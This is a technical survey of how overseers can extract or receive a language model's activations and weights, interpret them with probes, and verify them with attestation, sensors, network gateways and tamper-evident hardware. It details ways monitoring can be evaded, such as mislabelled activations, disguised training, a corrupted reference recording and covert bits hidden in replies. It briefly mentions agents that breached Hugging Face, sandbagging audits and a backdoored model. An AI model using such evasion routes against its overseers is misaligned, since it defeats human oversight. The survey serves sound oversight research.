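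Large models also run on many GPUs, which may hold different layers or different parts of the same layer, so an overseer has to combine memory copies from several GPUs. If two copies start one millisecond apart, they capture the model's computation at points about four layers apart. A server also processes many users' requests together, so the overseer has to work out which numbers belong to which conversation. Reading the traffic between the GPUs with a network tap avoids some of these problems but not the semantic gap.

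Weights are a much more realistic target because they don't change while a deployed model is serving users. A memory image could show which weights were loaded on a particular machine at a particular time, which would help an overseer confirm that the weights used for replay are the ones in use. However, it wouldn't show which weights were loaded on other machines, or on the same machine an hour later.

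The overseer could avoid taking away a copy that could leak by hashing the weights on site and comparing the hash with an earlier commitment, much like the identity check that Tlaie and Farrell propose. An ordinary hash can work because stored weights, unlike activations, don't vary with rounding. But the two sides would first have to agree on a format, because serving software often rearranges or compresses the weights when it loads them.

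### How confidential computing blocks a reader

Many newer servers can prevent this kind of reading. In an ordinary server, whoever controls the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that remove this ability. Companies that rent servers use it to protect their data from the cloud provider.

Intel and AMD make processors that can encrypt a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor can't obtain. Nvidia extended this protection to GPUs with the H100. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks outside reads of its protected memory, and data travels encrypted between the GPU and the protected virtual machine. The computer's owner can still switch it off, but can't use the hypervisor to read or change the protected programs' data.

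Memory protection also blocks a monitor in the hypervisor, even if the monitor belongs to an overseer. Oygenblik and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. They expect the method to still work on a complete, readable copy of protected memory, but the protection is meant to prevent anyone from getting one.

The use of confidential computing, like a refusal of access, is hard to interpret, because a developer may only want to stop a cloud company or a hacker from stealing its weights. The developer could turn it off for an inspection, but this would expose the weights during that time.

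### How attestation can vouch for an export

The same hardware can make an export more trustworthy. Protected programs on a server are useful to a remote customer only if the customer can confirm that the protection is on and the right programs are running. The hardware lets the customer confirm both through a process called attestation.

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
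2. When the system starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software it loads, called measurements.
3. The overseer sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements, its security settings and the random number.
5. The overseer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the measurements with those of the software it expects.

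An overseer needs reports from both the processor and the GPU. The GPU's report covers its identity, its built-in software and whether confidential mode is on. The processor's report covers the software in the protected virtual machine, which can include a program for exporting activations that the overseer has reviewed. Unless the developer breaks the hardware's protection, it then can't substitute a different program unnoticed or use the hypervisor to alter the activations before the program signs and sends them.

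Because the feature keeps the machine's owner out of the protected memory, it both blocks extraction and supports export. In 2014, when Intel was developing SGX, an early technology of this kind, Jain and colleagues suggested that such hardware could protect monitoring code placed inside an untrusted system. SGX lets an operating system manage an application's memory without being able to read it, and an overseer would want similar protection for its exporting program.

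The semantic gap is also much smaller for a program inside the protected virtual machine, because the model's software can send it each activation vector already labelled by layer and token. But the overseer then has to review that software too, since it supplies both the labels and the values. A language model's serving software is large and changes often, and the overseer has to approve new measurements after each update.

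A valid measurement identifies the software that the machine loaded, but it doesn't show that the software is free of bugs. If the machine loads the weights later from a separate file, the measurements may not cover them unless the reviewed program also hashes that file and reports the result.

Researchers have published physical attacks on confidential computing, and Intel and AMD have responded that their products are not designed to prevent attacks that require physical access to the hardware. This is a bigger problem for oversight than for ordinary cloud customers, because the developer may own the building and employ the people who maintain the machines. An overseer who relies on attestation would therefore also need some control over who can open the machines, for example through sealed enclosures.

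## Studies of models whose internals are hard to interpret

An overseer who has genuine activations, whether or not the developer cooperated, still has to interpret them. This can be hard even with an ordinary model if the developer hasn't disclosed its layout. The developer may also have retrained the model since the overseer built its probes, or disguised the model's structure to protect trade secrets. Some newer models may do part of their reasoning in activations instead of text.

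### Ordinary models with undisclosed layouts

To use a record of activations, an overseer needs to know how many layers the model has, how long its vectors are, and which numbers belong to which layer and token. Outsiders can work this out for standard software, as Oygenblik and colleagues did for 30 models.

A developer that exports its model's internals can also supply their layout and labelled examples for training probes, but its description of the layout may be false. If the developer labels layer 20's vectors as layer 40's, by mistake or on purpose, a probe trained for layer 40 gives meaningless scores. An overseer with the weights would notice the mislabelling when replaying the model's computation. An overseer that extracts the data itself gets the true bytes but must work out what they represent, a problem known as the semantic gap.

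*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines a combination of cooperative and non-cooperative access. The developer declares, in a fixed format, where the weights and data are in memory, and trusted system software checks the declaration. The paper lists this check as an open research problem, even if the overseer already has trustworthy system software that can read the machine's memory, because the check has to work "despite any potential obfuscation".

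### One model in many coordinate systems

The individual numbers in a vector have no fixed meaning, even when the overseer knows which layer the vector comes from. Engineers can rotate the vectors that pass between a transformer's layers and adjust the weights to compensate, without changing the output. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this property to compress language models.

Suppose a vector has only two values, (3, 4). A quarter turn makes it (−4, 3). If the next layer's weights include the reverse turn, that layer computes exactly what it did before. Many transformers also rescale vectors between layers with a step called RMSNorm, which depends only on a vector's length. The length is 5 before and after the turn, so the rescaling doesn't interfere. With X for the vectors, Q for the rotation and Qᵀ for its reverse:

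RMSNorm(XQ)Qᵀ = RMSNorm(X)

Engineers rotate a model's internal values to make the model cheaper to run. A format with 4 bits per value has only 16 levels, so one very large value leaves only a few levels for the rest. Rotation spreads large values out. For example, an eighth of a turn changes (10, 0) to about (7, 7). *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations to run models in 4 bits, and *ConQuR* (2026) optimises the rotation for this purpose. Engineers can build the main rotation into the weights in advance, which adds almost no computation when the model runs, according to the review *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026).

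A probe works in only one of these coordinate systems. A probe with weights (1, 0) scores the vector in the example at 3 before the quarter turn and −4 after it, although the model behaves identically. Separately trained models also end up with different coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and the same vector length. The probes did no better than chance. The overseer therefore needs to know which weights produced the activations and to have a probe that fits those weights.

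### Probes after a model update

Developers update their models often, and an update may change the activations enough to make an old probe unreliable. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to updated versions. Some updates only quantised the model to fewer bits. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small addition to the weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model. Each case in the table is one probe at one layer after one update.

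| Update | Cases | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | 1.9% | None |
| LoRA | 1,440 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Quantisation did almost no harm to the probes, but Duan didn't test methods that rotate the activations, as QuaRot does, so this result doesn't cover them. The damage also depended on what the probe detects. Across all updates, probes for personal information had a large drop in performance in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar.

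A second study is more reassuring. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied each one to the developer's chat version of its base model and to a reasoning model that another company had made by training the base on a stronger model's output. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in these later models, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

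A probe can still work after such a rotation because it measures only the part of a vector along its own direction. In a simplified case with two round clouds of points, a 30-degree rotation leaves 87% (cos 30°) of the separation between them. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88 to 98%, somewhat more than expected from the angles.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a public set of unsafe prompts and safe prompts that sound alarming, and Duan used the same set for the most stable probes. Neither study tested a probe for lying, which may be the probe an overseer needs most.

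Which token a probe reads may also matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes for a text's authorship between base models and their finished versions, and the probes performed nearly as well after the move when they read the tokens of the text itself. But at the last position, even probes trained on the finished version did worse than those trained on the base version in four of six model families, on at least one set of texts. Duan's probes all read the last token of the prompt.

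An overseer who reuses a probe's alarm threshold on another model can get many more false alarms even if the AUROC is stable, because AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks prompts. On a second set of prompts, Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. At the same threshold, they wrongly flagged 38 to 68% when applied to the reasoning models.

### Repairing a stale probe

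Fine-tuning usually moves the information a probe reads instead of erasing it. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also tested a repair that needs no labelled examples. It runs the same prompts through the old and new versions of the model, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations.

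This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its loss or rose above 0.70. Many probes did much better than that. The probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

Bakker and Louizos tried to make probes trained on one model work on unrelated models. They described each activation by its angles to the activations of 300 or 600 reference inputs. Rotating the coordinates doesn't change these angles, so the same probe can work on different models. The probes kept, on average, at least 85% of their advantage over chance in each kind of task when the best source model was chosen in advance. A probe trained on a model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 on one with 70 billion, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model.

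Some transfers failed completely. Probes that predict whether a model will solve a mathematics problem scored 0.52 when transferred to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored 0.79. The model's internals therefore contained information that the transferred probes missed. An overseer can't trust a transferred probe without first testing it on labelled data from the model in question.

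A developer that exports activations can help the overseer keep its probes working by announcing each update, running the overseer's prompts through both the old and new versions, and sending labelled activations. But if the developer runs the wrong version, the overseer will repair its probes for the wrong model. An overseer that extracts activations itself reads the model that is actually running, but may not notice an update. Hashing the weights would reveal the update, but not whether the probes still work. To repair them, the overseer would also have to send its own prompts to the model and find the matching activations in memory.

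### Obfuscation that protects trade secrets

A company that puts a model on customers' phones gives competitors a chance to copy it, so researchers have developed ways to make such models hard to read. *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (2018) distinguished obfuscation, such as removing meaningful layer names, from encryption, which protects better but makes the app do extra work to decrypt the model. Few of the common frameworks then supported obfuscation, and the study's researchers knew of none that supported encryption.

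Later tools hide more of a model's internals. *ModelObfuscator* (2023) disguises a model's structure and parameters as well as its names. In tests, it resisted tools that read model files and did not reduce the models' performance, but it enlarged the accompanying software library. *DynaMO* (2024) also obfuscates the intermediate results, the activations an overseer would want. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) includes a system that protects keys and values, the data that Xu and colleagues recovered from phones.

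These defences are meant to stop thieves, but they would also hinder an overseer who reads memory from outside. It is less clear how much they would hinder a determined expert, because the evidence comes mostly from automatic tools and small models. Some barriers are weak. For example, *THEMIS* (2025) reconstructs editable versions of phone models whose file format is read-only.

Export avoids this difficulty if the developer cooperates, because the developer has the unobfuscated original and can send its activations in an ordinary format, while extraction faces the full difficulty. Obfuscation therefore creates a larger difference in difficulty between the two designs than an ordinary undisclosed layout does. However, a developer that keeps its model in its own data centre probably has less reason to obfuscate it than one that ships the model to millions of phones.

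### Models that reason in activations

Most reasoning models write out their steps as text, but a latent-reasoning model carries out some or all of them in its activations. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes two ways to do this. In vertical recurrence, also called recurrent depth or looping, the model repeatedly refines its activations before it produces the next token. In horizontal recurrence, it carries information forward from earlier tokens as vectors instead of words.

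The issue became prominent in September 2026, when *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) covered reports that GPT-6 Astra loops in this way. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was committed to keeping its models' chain of thought interpretable. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) treats the architecture as a rumour and questions whether looping hides reasoning at all. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design but has said that Astra can do far more tasks without any chain of thought than earlier models could.

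Looping, or running a model's layers more than once per token, would complicate the record of activations. A model that ran through all 80 of its layers four times would produce 320 vectors per token, and each would need a label for the pass as well as the layer.

Experiments on small models suggest that outsiders can read some latent reasoning. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained models with up to about a billion parameters to replace written steps with six vectors. They then checked which words or numbers the model would most likely produce if it turned each vector into text. One problem asked how long someone spent on three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus. The vectors yielded 30, 40 and 70, the two subtotals and the total in the correct solution.

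Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the full expected solution up to 65 to 93% of the time when the models answered arithmetic problems correctly, and less often when the answer was wrong. A second method, which doesn't need the solution in advance, confirmed a line of reasoning for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. This is a serious limitation for oversight, because an overseer is looking for reasoning it doesn't expect.

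Finding a readable pattern in a model also doesn't prove that the model used it. On logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer when the researchers removed the latent steps. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found that models without recurrence, and even untrained models, show patterns that earlier researchers had attributed to latent reasoning.

Probes may work where decoding into words doesn't. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites an experiment by Ramjee on a latent-reasoning model with a planted backdoor. A probe on the latent vectors detected misaligned reasoning even when the output looked aligned. This is encouraging, but the experiment covered one kind of planted behaviour.

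For these models, export by the developer is only slightly better than extraction. The developer can say which pass or step each vector belongs to but may not know what the vector means. It may also have trouble labelling examples for a probe, since it can't read the reasoning either. If models write less of their reasoning as text, overseers will need activations more but have less text to check their probes against.

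### Limits that remain with the full weights

Theoretical computer scientists have proved that some networks can contain hidden behaviours that nobody can find efficiently, even with the full weights. The proofs assume, as modern encryption does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. They apply to particular kinds of network and don't show that any deployed model contains such a behaviour. The proofs already assume the inspector has all the weights, so switching from export to extraction would not make these behaviours easier to find.

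An overseer often doesn't need to rule out every hidden behaviour. Baker and colleagues point out that an overseer checking a record of past computation only needs to know that hidden behaviour didn't occur too often on the recorded inputs, which it can test by replaying a sample of them. This test provides little evidence about how the model would respond to inputs it hasn't yet received.

### Disclosure as a condition of deployment

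A regulator could respond to secret or disguised architectures by making disclosure a condition of deployment. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers share the relevant details of a model's architecture, in a form that can be validated, with qualified outsiders such as government agencies and evaluators working inside the company. Disclosure rules already exist for simpler systems. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) lists an Idaho law that guarantees access to the model and its training data, while the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems guarantee documentation and provide access to the model and training data on request.

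Disclosing a model's architecture risks leaks. Davies and Bearman quote Anthropic as saying that it would "generally seek" to share architecture details with outside evaluators when those details are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but that they carry a high risk of inadvertent leaks. A new architecture is probably a more valuable secret than an ordinary one, so the risk to a developer would be greatest when an overseer most needs the details.

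Compliance could also slow engineers down. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to structure their code in expected ways so that an overseer can check it. They note that developers may then have to submit two versions, one that is easy to check and one that runs at the original speed. They add that formal proofs about code could severely restrict how engineers write it.

An overseer with the weights can test a disclosed architecture by building it, loading the weights and comparing its outputs with the deployed model's. Without the weights, the overseer has to trust the developer's description, as it does with an unchecked export.

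## Design studies of monitoring hardware that does not rely on the developer

An overseer who doesn't have a model's weights and has no reason to trust the developer's description of the model could use hardware that the developer doesn't control. Researchers have designed several kinds, from sensors on a chip's power cable to devices that record a data centre's traffic, but have built and tested very few. Most of the designs would check what work a data centre is doing, for instance whether it is secretly training a model, and only a few would give the overseer any activations.

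### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues surveyed these designs in July 2025, drawing on published research and 18 interviews with experts in fields such as computer security and hardware. They consider a treaty between rival states, where a government may collude with its own companies. They cover only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. Each side declares how it uses its chips, and the overseer checks whether the declarations are true and complete.

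The survey sorts the methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These could start soonest. A large violation would be hard to hide from everyone involved, since OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254. But a developer could limit secret work to a few loyal employees, so it is unclear how well these layers would work.

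The other three layers are technical.

| Layer | What the overseer gets | Works with existing chips? | Main unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Signed records of each chip's code and data, including activations if the rules require them | Only if their security features are strong enough | Securing a chip against its own owner |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that passes between machines | Yes between servers, but taps between individual chips need redesigned hardware | Showing from the traffic that the machines ran only the declared work |
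| Analogue sensors | Measurements such as power use and temperature | Yes | Working out how much computation a measurement represents |

Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

### Features built into the chips

In the on-chip layer, secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software. That software records each job and signs a certificate that identifies the model, code and data. The chip also counts its certificates, and the count can only go up, so the overseer would notice if the developer deleted one.

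This layer would give the overseer the fullest view of a chip's work. But the evidence comes from the developer's own chips, so it is closer to an attested export than to extraction. Such features also have a mixed security record. One expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had obtained. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies.

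Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in a chip after making it. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone, and replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion. An overseer could avoid this expense by attaching separate devices to developers' existing chips.

### Measuring power from outside

The simplest separate device is a power sensor. Baker and colleagues propose using such sensors to account for all of a data centre's computation. If the chips were active for a million hours and the declared work accounts for 900,000 of them, the developer has to explain the other 100,000. But a job may use anything from less than 1% to about 90% of a chip's capacity, so the missing hours could be secret training or just inefficient software.

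Two experiments in 2026 tested whether a sensor can identify the type of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other programs. A classifier distinguished training, inference (the ordinary running of a model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen. Training is recognizable because the chip's power draw drops briefly when it updates the model's weights.

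Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised the training in four ways and tested a classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that checked for the drop in power raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that flags any activity that looks different from recordings of permitted work, so the overseer needs no examples of cheating. On one H200 GPU, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary work, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

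That false-alarm rate is low for one chip, but if 100,000 chips each had such a sensor, the overseer would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The method also depends on an honest reference recording of the permitted work. Kimpson found that if the operator trains a model while the overseer is making this recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without showing any sign of a fault.

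These are the most thoroughly tested parts of the technical layers, but each experiment used a single GPU, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. An overseer could also learn from the sensors only that a chip was running a model at a certain time, and nothing about the model's activations.

### The mutual-trust problem

A developer has good reason to refuse a device the overseer built. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals to recover a neural network's weights or the text users had typed. A device that copies network traffic could steal even more, or sabotage the machines. The overseer has equally good reason to reject a device the developer built, because it could send false readings.

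Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer and the overseer agree on one simple, public design for the monitoring devices. The developer would scan the devices, take apart a random sample, and limit how much data the devices can send out. The overseer would use suppliers it trusts and put the devices in enclosures that reveal tampering.

A simple sensor is easier to verify than a processor, whose maker could hide a malicious circuit among billions of legitimate ones. A 2026 survey of ways to check how a chip was designed and manufactured, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

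Baker and colleagues borrow several practices from nuclear inspectors, who have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses tamper-evident cameras in nuclear facilities. Its inspectors read the logs of monitoring devices on site while the facility's owner supervises, so the devices don't have to transmit anything. The owner can inspect a random sample of the devices for hidden functions, and its representatives accompany the inspectors throughout. These practices let the inspectors rely on their equipment and let the owner control what information leaves the site.

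The IAEA visits facilities during construction to look for hidden rooms and pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres. They add that in nuclear non-proliferation, others may presume that a state is breaking the rules if it refuses to cooperate. An AI treaty could adopt the same presumption, which would make refusals of access easier to interpret.

The comparison with nuclear monitoring has limits. A camera in a nuclear facility records who moved what, but an AI monitor may handle model weights or users' conversations, which a rival would want to steal. Supervised visits may not be enough to protect this data.

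### A gateway without a shared processor

Cankaya and colleagues' gateway, a June 2026 design, does not need a processor that both sides trust. It sits on the links between a data centre and the outside world.

1. All traffic into and out of the data centre passes through the gateway. Guards and inspections ensure that there is no other route.
2. The gateway overwrites technical details that could carry hidden messages, such as connection numbers, and sends the data out on a fixed schedule. Where it needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.
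3. The overseer's processor computes a hash of the content and sends only the hash to the overseer, along an optical fibre.
4. A splitter on that fibre diverts some of the light to the developer, who computes the same hashes and checks that nothing else is leaving.
5. The developer stores the original data. The overseer later picks some of the hashes, and the developer has to produce data that match them.
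6. A separate secure facility runs the model again on the recorded inputs and checks that it gives the recorded outputs.

The splitter is a passive optical part with no software, so both sides can rely on the physics of light instead of trusting its supplier. An optical isolator prevents the developer from using its copy of the signal to interfere with the overseer's copy.

Hashes can still leak information if they cover too little text. A model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covered one token in a standard message, the overseer could hash every possibility in advance and look up which token produced each hash. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or computing one hash for a group of messages.

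They also estimated the storage needed for a data centre with 100,000 GPUs that produces 200 million tokens per second. In the worst case, each token travels in its own message of about 200 bytes, and the developer has to keep 1,260 petabytes a year. At early 2026 prices, the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. The overseer would store 200 petabytes of hashes, or 2 petabytes if each hash covered 100 messages.

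Nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits per second, while one typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. The gateway's individual parts do exist. The German stock exchange, for example, uses dozens of similar network taps to record trades. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

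The largest remaining weakness is in the model's replies. A replay has to tolerate small rounding differences, which leave room to hide roughly 0.1 bits per token. Across 200,000 busy GPUs, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a terabyte in less than three days. Software that makes the model's output exactly repeatable would reduce this leak.

The gateway captures traffic, such as prompts and replies, but not activations. Exported activations need an outside check, and the gateway's record could still provide one if the secure facility replayed a sample of it.

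### A place to run the model again

The facility in the last step creates another trust problem, because the developer has to bring in its weights and its users' data. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss rerunning part of a developer's declared work in a data centre that all sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order".

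Baker and colleagues describe how such a trusted cluster might work. The overseer supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. The developer controls the surrounding room, where it blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave and limits how much information goes out. In the strictest version, the overseer learns only whether the developer complied. If the overseer ran a probe, the cluster could release only the score.

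An exact replay may require the same type of chip the developer uses, and the overseer may not trust the chip's manufacturer. The overseer could simulate the chip on other hardware, but one of the experts warned that this would take about 10,000 times as much computation. At that rate, one second of the original work would take nearly three hours on comparable hardware.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a design meant to remove the need to trust fast chips. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. In the proposed design, fast, untrusted chips rerun the model, while small, simple processors from each side compute the hashes, compare the results and control what data leaves. The design keeps confidential data at the monitored site.

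The draft also suggests that developers could supply hashes or projections of their models' activations, so that the overseer could distinguish between computations that produce the same text. The overseer could provide random numbers for calculating these hashes or projections while the model is running, which would make the results harder to prepare in advance.

A software bug or a cosmic ray that changes one bit in memory could cause a mismatch in the trusted cluster, so a mismatch wouldn't prove that the developer cheated. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate one, since a treaty would soon collapse if every fault counted as a violation.

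### Taps between the accelerators

An overseer could obtain activations more directly by tapping the links between a data centre's accelerators (the GPUs and similar chips that run the models). Cankaya and colleagues promised separate work on this, which doesn't seem to have appeared as a paper by early December 2026. But Cankaya had already written a research note on the subject. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, last updated in April 2026, examines taps at the edge of the data centre and inside it.

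When a model runs on several accelerators, the links inside a data centre carry its activations and, during training, gradients (the corrections that training makes to the weights). If the data centre in the storage example ran a model with the dimensions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the activation vectors from all layers would total about 262 terabytes per second, roughly 6,500 times the volume of the outgoing messages. Only some of these vectors cross a link, but Cankaya still expects that taps inside the data centre would have to record random samples.

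Longer links use optical fibre, which a splitter can tap without delaying the traffic, although it weakens the signal. Within a rack, accelerators usually communicate over copper, which is much harder to tap. A device has to receive the electrical signal and resend it, which adds a delay of at least about 60 nanoseconds each time. Alternatively, the maker of the network switches could build a monitoring port into its chips. Cankaya expects either approach to need at least a year before manufacturing could begin.

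A tap between racks misses the traffic that copper carries within each rack. If a model fits in a single rack, the tap captures none of its activations. If a developer splits an 80-layer model evenly across four racks, activations cross between racks only after layers 20, 40 and 60. An overseer whose probe reads layer 30 would have to train a new probe for one of those layers or use the weights to recompute layer 30's activations.

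Encryption is another obstacle. Baker and colleagues point out that taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the developer shares the keys. The semantic gap also remains. They list the analysis of tapped traffic as an unsolved problem, even for the simpler task of confirming that a cluster ran only its declared work.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre would add less than 0.01% to its cost, and optical taps inside it about 0.2 to 1.5%. For a $10 billion data centre, that is less than $1 million at the edge and $20 to $150 million inside. Nobody has yet installed the equipment for this purpose.

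### Memory monitors and sealed enclosures

Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by James Petrie to monitor traffic between an accelerator and its memory using a chiplet, a small chip packaged with larger ones. Such a monitor could in principle capture activations that the accelerator writes to memory, even if they never cross a network link, but not those that stay inside the processor.

The chiplet would come closer to continuous extraction than the other designs, but it would probably require new accelerators. Manufacturers package the memory and the processor together, and Baker and colleagues consider it very difficult to add a tap between them. The data also moves at terabytes per second, so the monitor would have to select or summarise it immediately. The chiplet would reduce the overseer's dependence on the developer's software, but the overseer would have to trust whoever made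 it.

Scher and Thiergart describe a less ambitious design that puts a secure processor next to the accelerator. This processor could save snapshots of the accelerator's memory and compare them with the declared work. An enclosure around both would destroy the accelerator if it detected tampering. Like other memory images, the snapshots would probably be more useful for examining weights than activations.

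In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of this hardware in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a detailed study of this approach, still listed a trustworthy processor and a tamper-evident enclosure as future projects.

Baker and colleagues also suggest a way to check a cluster's memory without reading it. The overseer sends the cluster enough random data to fill most of its memory, then asks for the data back. If the cluster returns all of it, little room was left for an undeclared model. This gives the overseer no activations, but it could help show that no other model was in memory during the check.

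All these designs depend on keeping the developer from altering the hardware. TamperSec, a company whose work Cankaya and colleagues credit to Happel, is developing physical enclosures for AI hardware. The company claims, in a hiring post by jonathan h on LessWrong, that the enclosures prevent even nanometre-scale changes to the chips.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* addresses hidden communication, which could let a developer bypass the network taps. It proposes combining cheap enclosures with sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections, and estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the price of the monitored cluster. This estimate excludes the guards and inspectors, whom Cankaya's system would also need. Cankaya doesn't expect seals and cameras alone to stop a highly capable state in the near future, and assumes that people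 or sensors will watch the hardware as long as it is in use.

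## The access developers have granted and the law can compel

No overseer uses such monitoring hardware yet, so outsiders have seen inside closed models only with the developer's help. That help grew in late 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access to its systems. These evaluators have much more access than earlier testers had, but mostly to documents, transcripts and models they can query. Of OpenAI's four agreements and Anthropic's agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, only one centres on reading a model's internals.

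### From outside testing to embedded assessment

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the company's terms at the end of 2025. Evaluators signed non-disclosure agreements and by default received models that OpenAI meant to release. For some tests, OpenAI provided models with fewer safeguards or let evaluators read the chain of thought. The company had to review and approve anything evaluators planned to publish. Its contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models, and any work evaluators produced with those models, as confidential.

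In one case, outsiders reviewed OpenAI's experiments instead of running their own. OpenAI had retrained its open-weight model gpt-oss to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it, which takes equipment that few other organisations have. Over several weeks it shared its methods and results with the reviewers and changed the final procedure in response to their advice. Such a review can catch a flawed method, but the reviewers have to trust the results the developer reports.

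A few months later, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. But each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

Pressure for deeper access rose after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company developing it long before release. The risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't test by querying the model.

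In September 2026, the chief executives of both companies promised outside evaluators employee-like access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published the same month by the research institute GovAI, recommends that such assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The outside investigation of the breach was much narrower. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers had six days and seven agreed questions, and they could not query the main model involved.

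If all three worked eight hours a day for all six days, they had 144 hours. That is slightly less than the auditors had in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, where they misjudged four of five models. Someone investigating a known incident has a better idea of what to look for than those auditors did, but six days is still very short.

For investigators who want activations, the ban on queries is a bigger obstacle than the lack of time. Without queries they can't rerun the model, so they depend on the records the company kept and is willing to show.

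### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October 2026. It gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions.

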